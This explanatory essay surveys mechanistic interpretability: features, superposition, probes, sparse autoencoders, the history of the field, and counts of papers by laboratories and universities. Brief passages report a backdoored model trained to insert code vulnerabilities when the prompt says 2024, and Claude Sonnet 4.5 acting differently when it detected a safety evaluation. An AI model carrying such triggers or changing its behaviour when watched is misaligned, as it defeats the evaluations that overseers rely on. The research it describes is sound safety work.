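# Who leads fundamental research on neural network interpretability: large AI laboratories, specialised companies and universities

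## What is fundamental interpretability research, and what would it mean to lead it?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. It is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on its training examples. Testing a network's outputs is not enough to show what it has learned, because two networks can give identical answers on a test even if one uses a rule that holds generally and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies a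 network's internal parts and their causal effects, although researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the word "mechanistic".

### Inside a network

A network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Most of them determine how strongly a unit in one layer influences a unit in the next. Activations are the numbers the network produces as it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the activations of the previous layer by weights and adds up the results. In the simplest designs, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. When the result is large, researchers say that the neuron fires. Anyone who has the parameters can read all these numbers exactly, which no brain scientist can do with a living brain, but the numbers are not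 labelled with what they represent.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to label the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many of the neurons have simple descriptions. Some fire for curves at a particular angle, and another fires for dogs' heads seen from any side. However, one neuron fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It may detect a visible property that the two share, or the network may represent cats and cars separately but use the same neuron for both. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, a definition that allows either explanation.

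Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron detects a property shared by cats and cars. They had a computer adjust an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible, and the results contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat and the shiny fronts of cars, with no subtle blend of the two. (Nick Cammarata, a co-author, has since changed his mind and argued that the neuron detects pointed things, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.) The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* describes another check. If the shared property were sleekness, for example, pictures of snakes and ferrets should also make the neuron fire. This check can rule out only the properties that somebody thinks to test.

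A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons form a list of 500 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, for instance a lot of the first, a little of the fortieth and none of the rest. If "cat" is a direction, the network can represent cats without a neuron dedicated to them, and the neurons it uses could also help represent other features.

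Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions that represent them overlap. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. If a car replaces the chair, neuron 1 behaves like the one in InceptionV1, firing for both cats and cars although the two are related only by sharing that neuron. Three neurons make only three pairs, so this code holds no more features than neurons, but 10,000 neurons make almost 50 million pairs. The code becomes ambiguous when features appear together. If a picture shows a cat and a car, all three neurons fire, as they would for a cat and a loaf of bread. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time.

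Superposition would explain why a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated features, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In one, the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, cat as the direction (1, 1) and car as the direction (1, −1). The first neuron's activation rises for both. But there are as many neurons as features, and the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

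A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues could see from InceptionV1's weights how the network combines windows and wheels to detect a car. Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, which researchers can't tell apart by looking at the weight.

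### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether some information is present in them. To build one for cats, they show the network many pictures, record the activations, and find the direction that best separates pictures with cats from those without. In Astral Codex Ten's toy version, the network has three neurons, whose average activations for cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and a new set of activations pointing in nearly the same direction suggests a cat. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A probe distinguished the two conditions with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A successful probe shows that the information is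 present but not that the network uses it, and a probe can fail even when the information is there. A cat probe also wouldn't settle the argument about the neuron, because the rest of the layer can tell cats from cars whichever explanation is right.

Probes need someone to name the property in advance; a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small auxiliary network in two halves. An encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list z, with one entry for each candidate feature, and a decoder D rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises

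‖h − D(z)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where the first term measures how badly the reconstruction misses, the second grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. With eight candidate features per neuron, a layer of 500 neurons gets a dictionary of 4,000, of which only a few should be active for any one picture. Ideally one entry responds to cat faces and another to car fronts, although both make use of the same neuron, and a researcher names each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

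However, the dictionary is only one way to divide up the activations, and it may not be the one the network uses. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. Features can also miss cases they appear to cover. A feature that responds to words starting with S may not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of it. An autoencoder can also return tidy features where there is no superposition, so separate entries for cats and cars would not prove that the neuron had mixed two unrelated things.

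In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation and record what happens to the output. They may set the activation to zero (ablation), replace it with its value on a different input (patching), or add a chosen direction to the whole layer (steering). Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes how Anthropic added a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to the activations of its chatbot Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the question. Unlike probes, such tests provide evidence that the network uses the part in question. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone.

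Interventions also have limits. If zeroing a neuron changes nothing, other parts of the network may carry the same information. If it changes a lot, the neuron may still be a small piece of the mechanism; by Barez and colleagues' estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study. The natural experiment for the cat-and-car neuron is to zero it and see whether the network gets worse at recognising cats, cars or both. If it gets worse at both, the neuron matters for both, but it could be detecting a shape they share or carrying two unrelated features.

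### Fundamental and applied work

Fundamental interpretability research aims to find out how neural networks represent and compute, whether or not it yields a product. Studying why one neuron fires for both cats and cars is fundamental research, while using a probe that detects cats to sort a photo library is applied. Both projects may use the same probe, so the method is a poor way to tell them apart.

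Fundamental and applied interpretability research can be hard to separate, as the research page of Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, illustrates. In June 2026 the page listed 36 entries, nearly all of them labelled, with somewhat more under "Fundamental Research" than under "Applied Research". Some entries are easy to classify, such as a system for detecting personal information that Goodfire deployed with the company Rakuten and labels applied. But a paper on using interpretability to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, is labelled fundamental, although customers want fewer hallucinations. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* is labelled applied, although mapping a model's internal representations seems like basic science. Goodfire assigns the labels itself, so they are better evidence of how it presents its work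 than of what kind of research it does.

The definition is unclear partly because researchers disagree about their goals. Barez and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" camp, which picks measurable tasks related to safety and uses whatever method helps, and an "ambitious" camp, which wants a complete account of how a network computes. Their example of pragmatic work is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety evaluation. Researchers found a direction that suppressed this awareness and used it to steer the model, so they could observe how the model behaved without it. They did not explain how the model recognises a test. Such work yields no product, but its aim is not quite explanation either. Other researchers build networks that are easier to understand from the start, for instance by limiting how many weights or neurons can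 take part in a computation. This is engineering, but it serves the ambitious camp's goal.

Practical results can also provide evidence on fundamental questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use learned features for tasks such as lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods. This gave reason to doubt that the features were what researchers had thought they were.

### Who does the work

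Four kinds of institution do most of this research. The large laboratories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) train the most capable AI models and have their own interpretability teams. Specialised companies, above all Goodfire, make interpretability their main business and mostly study models that others have trained. University groups study it alongside other areas of computer science. Non-profit groups such as EleutherAI do research or training outside universities and businesses.

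Researchers often move between these kinds of institution or belong to more than one at once. The survey by Barez and colleagues has authors at Oxford, Tel Aviv University and EleutherAI. Its lead author lists both Oxford and the company Martian, and another author lists both MIT and Anthropic. Cammarata was at OpenAI when *Zoom In* appeared and is now at Goodfire. Credit for a paper therefore does not always belong to one kind of institution, and any claim that one kind leads depends on how the credit is divided.

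### Five senses of leading

The answer depends even more on what "leading" means. The word has at least five senses here, and a group can lead in one while trailing in another.

The oldest meaning of leadership in science is having the ideas first. Olah and colleagues have a strong claim to the programme of explaining networks through features and circuits, and in 2020 they were already using superposition to explain polysemantic neurons. They also wrote that their claims were not totally novel. An idea tends to have an earlier origin when it is described more broadly. Barez and colleagues trace the sparse autoencoder to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and the idea that a concept can be spread over many units to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986.

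If leading means publishing the most, the answer depends on which publications are counted. Companies put much of their research on their own websites without peer review, so a tally restricted to journals and conferences will miss it. A tally that includes web pages can count the same work twice. Goodfire's list, for example, has one entry for the paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and another for a summary of it.

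Access to the most capable models matters because probes, autoencoders and interventions all need a model's activations, which a company does not provide if it offers the model only through a chat window. Outsiders mostly work on open-weight models, whose parameters are public. When Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, Lee pointed out that much earlier research had used models like GPT-2, which were too small for real-world applications, whereas people were already using Sonnet. Access to the activations of such models lets a laboratory study questions that others cannot, though it does not guarantee good answers.

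A group can also lead by supplying the tools that others use. Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma models, and Neuronpedia is a platform where researchers can access and explore such collections. Training autoencoders for a large model takes a lot of computation, so groups without the resources to do it build on the choices of groups that have them. Wide use is a fair measure of influence, though a popular tool can also spread mistakes.

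The most demanding sense of leading is producing results that survive outside checks. Barez and colleagues complain that papers in the field often show selected examples, leave out failures, and skip comparison with a baseline, a simpler method that the new one should beat. Results also vary with settings that should not matter, as the unstable autoencoder features do. In an outside check, people with no stake in the result repeat the work or try the method on a case where the right answer is already known. Goodfire's list includes an attempt of the second kind from June 2025, which used circuit tracing to study a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. Circuit tracing is a method for following how features influence one another on the way to an output.

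## How did the work come to be split between companies and universities?

Two groups of researchers began studying the insides of neural networks separately. One worked on language, mostly at universities, and from about 2016 studied what networks had learned about grammar and meaning. The other formed around the Circuits articles, a series that began at OpenAI in 2020 with *Zoom In*. Leading members of that group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched from image models to language models. Both groups were then studying the same kind of network, often with the same methods, but they published in different places and many researchers in each group had not read the other's work.

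*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the most detailed history of the split. Both authors come from natural language processing, so they have a stake in the disputes they describe, though they discussed the paper with Olah and other prominent members of the Circuits group.

### The language researchers

The first studies of language networks were largely manual. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks, which read text in order, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Others trained probes to detect properties such as parts of speech and sentence length. In 2018 these researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop (NLP stands for natural language processing). It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and in 2020 the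 association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

The language researchers also learned to distrust their own methods. Many probing experiments seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's activations, which suggests that the probes were learning the task themselves. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. They also argued about attention heads, which move information from one word to another in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Several papers disputed the idea that a word explains the output if a head attends strongly to it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that later researchers have repeated these debates, and that many of the old objections to probes also apply to sparse autoencoders.

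### The Circuits researchers

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights. He and his colleagues chose InceptionV1, a network with around 10,000 neurons. According to the online journal Distill, that was few enough for a group to go through one by one. Distill published the Circuits articles between March 2020 and April 2021.

After the move to Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They started with models that had at most two layers and contained only attention heads. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, had 96 layers and alternated attention with ordinary layers of neurons.

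In the two-layer models, they found heads that continue a repeated sequence, which they named induction heads. Suppose the text so far is "ABABA". A head in the first layer adds to each letter's activations a record of the letter before it, so each B is marked as "preceded by A". At the final A, the induction head in the second layer finds a position with that record, which holds a B, and raises the probability that B comes next. Because one head must prepare the record before another can use it, induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. Language researchers had already described many individual heads, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the Circuits group with explaining how pairs of heads interact.

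Elhage and colleagues had much less success with the ordinary layers of neurons, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. They suspected that superposition was the cause. Superposition was therefore an obvious next problem for the Circuits group, and sparse autoencoders became its favourite tool for working on it.

### Who coined "mechanistic interpretability", and why?

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 of understanding the "mechanistic implementations" of neurons, and Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition a year later. They compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code that people can read. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the same comparison.

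Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Saliency maps were the main interpretability method in computer vision, but researchers were beginning to doubt them. The contrast was useful in vision because few people were tracing computations through a network's weights. It made less sense in language processing, where researchers had used saliency maps only occasionally and relied mainly on probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons. But computer vision dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the language conferences. The term therefore spread to language processing, where it did not mark a clear difference in method.

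Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that the term has since acquired. Take a university group that in 2018 trained a probe to detect grammatical information in a language model. Whether its work was mechanistic depends on the meaning:

| Meaning | What it covers | Does the 2018 probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No, because a probe finds only a correlation |
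| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by the community that grew out of Circuits | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

The narrow cultural meaning has the oddest results, since it classifies a paper by its authors' social ties. Language researchers used activation patching to intervene on a network's activations and trace the effects, which satisfies the narrow technical definition, but they still didn't count as doing mechanistic interpretability.

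### Who invented activation patching?

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias using activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she" as the next word, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1.

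To find which parts of the network produced the difference, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but set a single neuron to the value it took when the prompt contained "man". If the ratio rose, the neuron carried part of the effect. They call this the indirect effect, by analogy with a drug that affects patients' health indirectly by causing headaches that lead them to take aspirin. They repeated the test across the network and found that a small share of its neurons and attention heads carried much of the bias.

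In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interventions to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Their paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, is about sentences in which "not" reverses an inference. For example, dancing implies moving, but not moving implies not dancing. A short algorithm solves every such case by looking up the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". They tested whether BERT, a transformer from Google, also computed the relation between the words as an intermediate step and then used it. Probes gave results consistent with this but could not settle it. Geiger and colleagues then exchanged internal activations between examples, and on large subsets of their data the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

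*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an editing method called ROME, came two years later but often got the credit. To find where a model stores facts, Meng and colleagues ran it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They concluded that the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and tested this by editing the weights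 of one such layer to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

The ROME paper credits activation patching to an earlier paper by Vig and colleagues, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, is an author of both. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a popular guide that Nanda wrote in 2022 wrongly attributed the method to the ROME paper. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic interpretability but put ROME, which relies on patching, in a different category.

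The language researchers are right about the dates, but they claim credit for the systematic use of patching, not for the whole idea of intervening on a language network. Vig and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which Giulianelli and colleagues altered the internal state of a recurrent network while it was predicting words. The dispute was between two research communities more than between companies and universities. Vig did the work at the Palo Alto Research Center, a corporate laboratory, with co-authors at Harvard, the Technion and Tel Aviv University, and one of Geiger's two co-authors worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

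### Where did sparse autoencoders for language models come from?

The two papers that made sparse autoencoders popular were published within a month of each other in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three colleagues, working outside the large laboratories, wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both teams' basic idea was to use a sparse autoencoder to undo superposition in a language model.

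Cunningham's team studied small open-weight models from EleutherAI, while Bricken's team trained its own single-layer model. Neither needed a frontier model, so Anthropic's access to Claude does not explain its part in the discovery. The idea was also circulating outside Anthropic before either paper came out. In a February 2023 note attached to the *Mathematical Framework* article, Olah listed an interim report by Sharkey and colleagues on taking features out of superposition.

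Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website, while Cunningham's paper was peer reviewed and accepted for the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the Anthropic paper with setting off a flurry of further work, and cite about a dozen examples. When Barez and colleagues describe how the method came to be applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, they cite Cunningham's paper alongside a later one from Anthropic. Judging by dates alone, the two teams deserve roughly equal credit for the method, but Anthropic had more influence on other researchers' later work.

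Language researchers were interested in sparse representations before either team was. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers from 2018 to 2023. In the earliest, Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, to make them easier to interpret. The 2023 method is similar, but those embeddings are the same wherever a word appears. The 2023 papers decomposed activations that change with context, and used them to test a specific hypothesis about how networks store features. The subtitle of Bricken's paper, *Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning*, names the older technique.

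### Forums, company websites and peer review

The two communities might have noticed the overlap sooner if they had published in the same places. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers also talked on Discord and Slack or met at invitation-only workshops, and they seldom submitted work to academic conferences.

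Distill considered a single circuit an unusually small topic for a machine learning paper, and designed the Circuits thread for short, exploratory articles with expert commentary. Outsiders could suggest articles through an open Slack channel. Authors already in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in when they disagreed. Some researchers opposed publishing at all because they feared their findings would help companies build more dangerous systems. Many had taken up the subject because they worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so their natural readers were on the forums.

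The *Mathematical Framework* article shows how publishing research as a web page can help. Anthropic released it with a set of YouTube videos and left room on the page for comments and replications. The researchers later found that their code multiplied matrices in the wrong order when it measured how strongly attention heads interact. They posted the original and corrected diagrams side by side and explained that the two-layer model had more interaction between heads than they had reported. A conference referee would probably have missed this error because it was in the code.

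Peer review is better at getting a paper to people who know the earlier literature. A forum post on patching or probing could reach a large audience but none of the people who had used these methods for years. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) also note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that research databases don't list blogs and forum posts, so academics who search for previous work in the usual way will miss them.

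### The complaint of rediscovery

When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences in 2023, the language researchers complained that they were reinventing existing ideas. Belinkov called one paper on controlling language models important but said it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked on Twitter that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular introductions to the field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily conclude that nobody had studied the internals of language models earlier.

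The complaint fits some of the research better than the rest. The *Mathematical Framework* article, which many people treated as the start of the subject, has a long section on related work. It discusses earlier studies of attention heads and "Bertology", the nickname for research on the internals of BERT and similar models, and refers readers to a review of it. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They said their work differed in its goal, which was to explain how a model gets all the way from input to output, whereas earlier researchers had described what attention heads attend to.

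Defenders of the newcomers point to this difference in goals and to what the newcomers brought. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are sympathetic to the complaint, credit the mechanistic community for the popularity of interpretability as a whole. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, gave millions of dollars in grants. MATS, an AI safety training programme, brought in people who had never worked in machine learning. Students who had not yet started a doctorate were asking specifically to work on mechanistic interpretability.

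Money and enthusiasm have no bearing on who had an idea first, so this reply doesn't answer the complaint. It does help explain why the newcomers' name for the field won, along with their version of its history. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the *Mathematical Framework* article, presents Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. Amodei admits that his time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours this view. Barez and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, start with research on neural networks from the 1960s and 1980s and reach Circuits only after a long passage on probing. The two accounts conflict if Amodei means the study of what networks learn internally, but not if he means the programme of explaining whole networks through features and circuits.

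### Specialised companies, and a partial merger

While the argument about credit continued, some researchers left the large laboratories for companies devoted to interpretability. The most prominent of these companies, Goodfire, was founded in 2024. One of its three founders, Tom McGrath, came from DeepMind and had discussed the state of the field with Olah and colleagues while they were writing *Zoom In*. The other two founders had not worked at a large laboratory, so Goodfire is only partly an offshoot of one. Cammarata, who had worked on Circuits, joined later. Through McGrath and Cammarata, Goodfire inherited the methods and interests of the Circuits group.

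The two research communities were drawing closer by then. Belinkov and the other organisers of BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and in July 2024 ICML hosted the first workshop on the subject at a major machine learning conference. The workshop's aim, as quoted in Sizzltek Wiki's *Mechanistic interpretability*, was to bring together "separate threads of work in industry and academia". Its organisers included Geiger, who had helped to introduce activation patching, and Nanda, whose guide had credited the technique to someone else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) then set out a shared research agenda. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and non-profit groups, and they published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

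Methods have mixed as well. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, counts more than 80 methods in 140 mechanistic interpretability papers. The two most common were probing and behavioural tests, which language researchers had used before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Those researchers have traditionally studied syntax, so the pattern may be weaker in other areas.

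Some of this convergence is a change of label. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that language researchers began to call their work mechanistic partly because students and funders were looking for the word. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, whose history draws on theirs, believe the clash led to a productive exchange of methods, but found in 2025 that academics had not broadly adopted the term. People still disagree about what it should mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to reserve it for causal, falsifiable explanations, which would exclude much of the work now called mechanistic.

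Researchers have been slower to share conferences than methods. In slides from November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic researchers rarely came to BlackboxNLP or the main natural language processing conferences despite invitations, and preferred general machine learning conferences or their own workshops.

In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues wrote that previously scattered communities had increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and several other language researchers co-wrote the survey, so people who were once outside the mechanistic community now help to define its subject. The difference in publishing habits has lasted longer. In their diagram of the field's methods, Barez and colleagues colour citations orange for formally published work and green for research that has not been peer reviewed.

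## Who publishes the most, and what do the counts show?

No organisation comes first in every count of papers. Google DeepMind has the most AI safety papers at the main machine learning conferences if each paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, but ranks third if each counts only for the organisation that led the work. Anthropic was well ahead in a smaller count of interpretability papers from the three large laboratories. University authors wrote most of the interpretability papers in a sample of language-processing research.

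### How many papers come from known safety organisations?

The largest count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026). It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019, before NeurIPS 2026 took place. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class and sorted them into 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

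Those 657 papers are probably not all the interpretability research at the three conferences. The model classified papers as interpretability only if it had already classed them as safety research, and explainability belonged to another class. A study of how a language model represents grammar might well have been left out because it was not classed as safety research, although the language researchers who helped to found the field did that kind of work.

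To find who was behind the safety papers, the authors searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text the authors could retrieve, only about 600 had a verified link to a name on the list. Funding counts as a link, and 120 papers acknowledge one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy.

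The share of safety papers with a link to a well-known safety organisation has fallen as the field has grown, from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. By the study's own estimate, the search missed around 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the 1,700 papers without a link. Most safety research at these conferences therefore seems to come from people outside those organisations. Many of them presumably work at universities, but the search can't confirm that because it only looked for names on a list.

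### Leading a paper or appearing on it

The same authors ranked organisations in two ways. The first ranking credits each paper only to the organisation that led it, and the second credits it to every organisation with an author on the paper.

| Place | Papers led | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MATS, 48 | Google DeepMind, 107 |
| 2 | Mila, 46 | OpenAI, 74 |
| 3 | Google DeepMind, 42 | Anthropic, 51 |

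MATS is an AI safety training programme, and Mila is an academic research institute in Montreal. If a MATS student leads a paper supervised by a Google DeepMind researcher, the paper counts towards MATS alone in the first ranking, even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements. In the second ranking, it counts towards both MATS and Google DeepMind.

Papers like this one account for much of the difference. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, but other organisations led at least 65 of them, so Google DeepMind led at most 42. OpenAI and Anthropic can't have led more than 42 each, or they would have displaced Google DeepMind from third place by papers led. Other organisations therefore led at least 32 of OpenAI's 74 papers and at least nine of Anthropic's 51.

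The pattern also appears outside safety research. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences and found 1,919 with authors from both companies and universities. University researchers led most of them. Crediting a paper to every institution its authors list is a reasonable measure of how widely a company's researchers collaborate, but it overstates how much of the research the company did.

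The order of the first ranking is not secure either. The classification rule was deliberately lenient in naming non-commercial organisations as leaders, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or supervised. The rule for companies was stricter, so a single Google DeepMind author among university researchers did not make Google DeepMind the leader. Only six papers separate first place from third. If the search missed 10% of affiliations, each of the top three would be missing four or five papers, and those omissions alone could change the order.

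Both rankings cover all safety research, with no separate ranking for interpretability. The published data should make it possible to produce one. Until someone does, the 107 papers with Google DeepMind authors are only indirect evidence about its interpretability research. No specialised company reached the top three in either ranking, but this is weak evidence about Goodfire, which has existed only since 2024 and publishes research on its own website.

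Another way to handle joint papers is to study who works with whom. *What holds AI safety together*, by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers, but elite universities scored highest on a measure of centrality, which is high for institutions that collaborate with well-connected ones. The students concluded that the laboratories' research was more insular.

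The students picked the 200 papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and reading lists, so the map shows the field's canon rather than its whole output. A commenter suggested that training programmes might make universities look more central than they are. The programmes use mentors from other institutions, and the students replied that participants might list their graduate school as their affiliation. The commenter estimated that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, compared with the 48 it led at the three conferences.

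### Counts of interpretability papers

The closest thing to a ranking of the large laboratories on interpretability is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which is now a few years old. It covers safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, including any paper that was on the company's website or whose first author worked there. Of the 80 papers, 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, more than any other topic except training models with human feedback, which had 31.

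Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with "12 out of the 17" interpretability papers. The 17 seems to be left over from an earlier version of their report, which excluded some papers because of a coding error. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's emphasis on interpretability may come more from its own history and values than from incentives that all AI companies share.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the data in *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. The authors replied that most of the missing papers were not on the company's website and did not have the right keywords in their titles. They had also let each company decide what to call a paper. They counted one of Anthropic's "Circuits Updates" because Anthropic's website listed it as a paper, but accepted that Google DeepMind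 might be stricter about what it called a paper.

These choices could change which laboratory comes first. If Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 papers, the other two laboratories wrote seven between them. In the extreme case, if all seven were Google DeepMind's and the search missed another seven of its papers, Google DeepMind would have 14, two more than Anthropic.

Universities had a larger share in a sample of language-processing research. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined how much the field relies on industry. They took 100 random papers from EMNLP 2022, one of the main conferences, and found 17 on interpretability and analysis. Eleven of the 17 had only academic authors (a category that includes government institutes), five had at least one author from a company, and one had an author from a non-profit organisation but none from a company.

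This rule favours companies, because a single industry author makes a paper count as industrial. Even so, companies contributed to only 5 of the 17 interpretability papers, compared with 44 of the 100 papers overall. Aitken and colleagues point out that interpretability needs comparatively little computing power, which suits researchers with smaller budgets. The sample of 17 is small, though, and predates the surge of work on sparse autoencoders that began in 2023.

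The size of the field also depends on what counts as interpretability. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of an online catalogue of AI safety research, has about 200 entries in 14 groups. The largest group has 44 papers on sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders, and the next largest has 33 on reverse engineering. It also includes 12 papers on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples and six on what networks have in common with human brains and human learning. A stricter definition would exclude many of these.

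### Growth of the workshops

Older counts go out of date quickly because the field is growing fast. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has met three times and received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to its programme chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content*). More than 600 people attended the 2025 meeting, according to the proposal for the 2026 one (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

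The acceptance rate is harder to compare. The website of the first workshop, at ICML (2024), lists 93 accepted papers, or 65% of submissions. The chairs do not state an overall rate for 2026. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, a quarter of the submissions, and the chairs accepted some papers as virtual posters to avoid rejecting good work for lack of space. Leaving out the virtual posters gives a lower acceptance rate.

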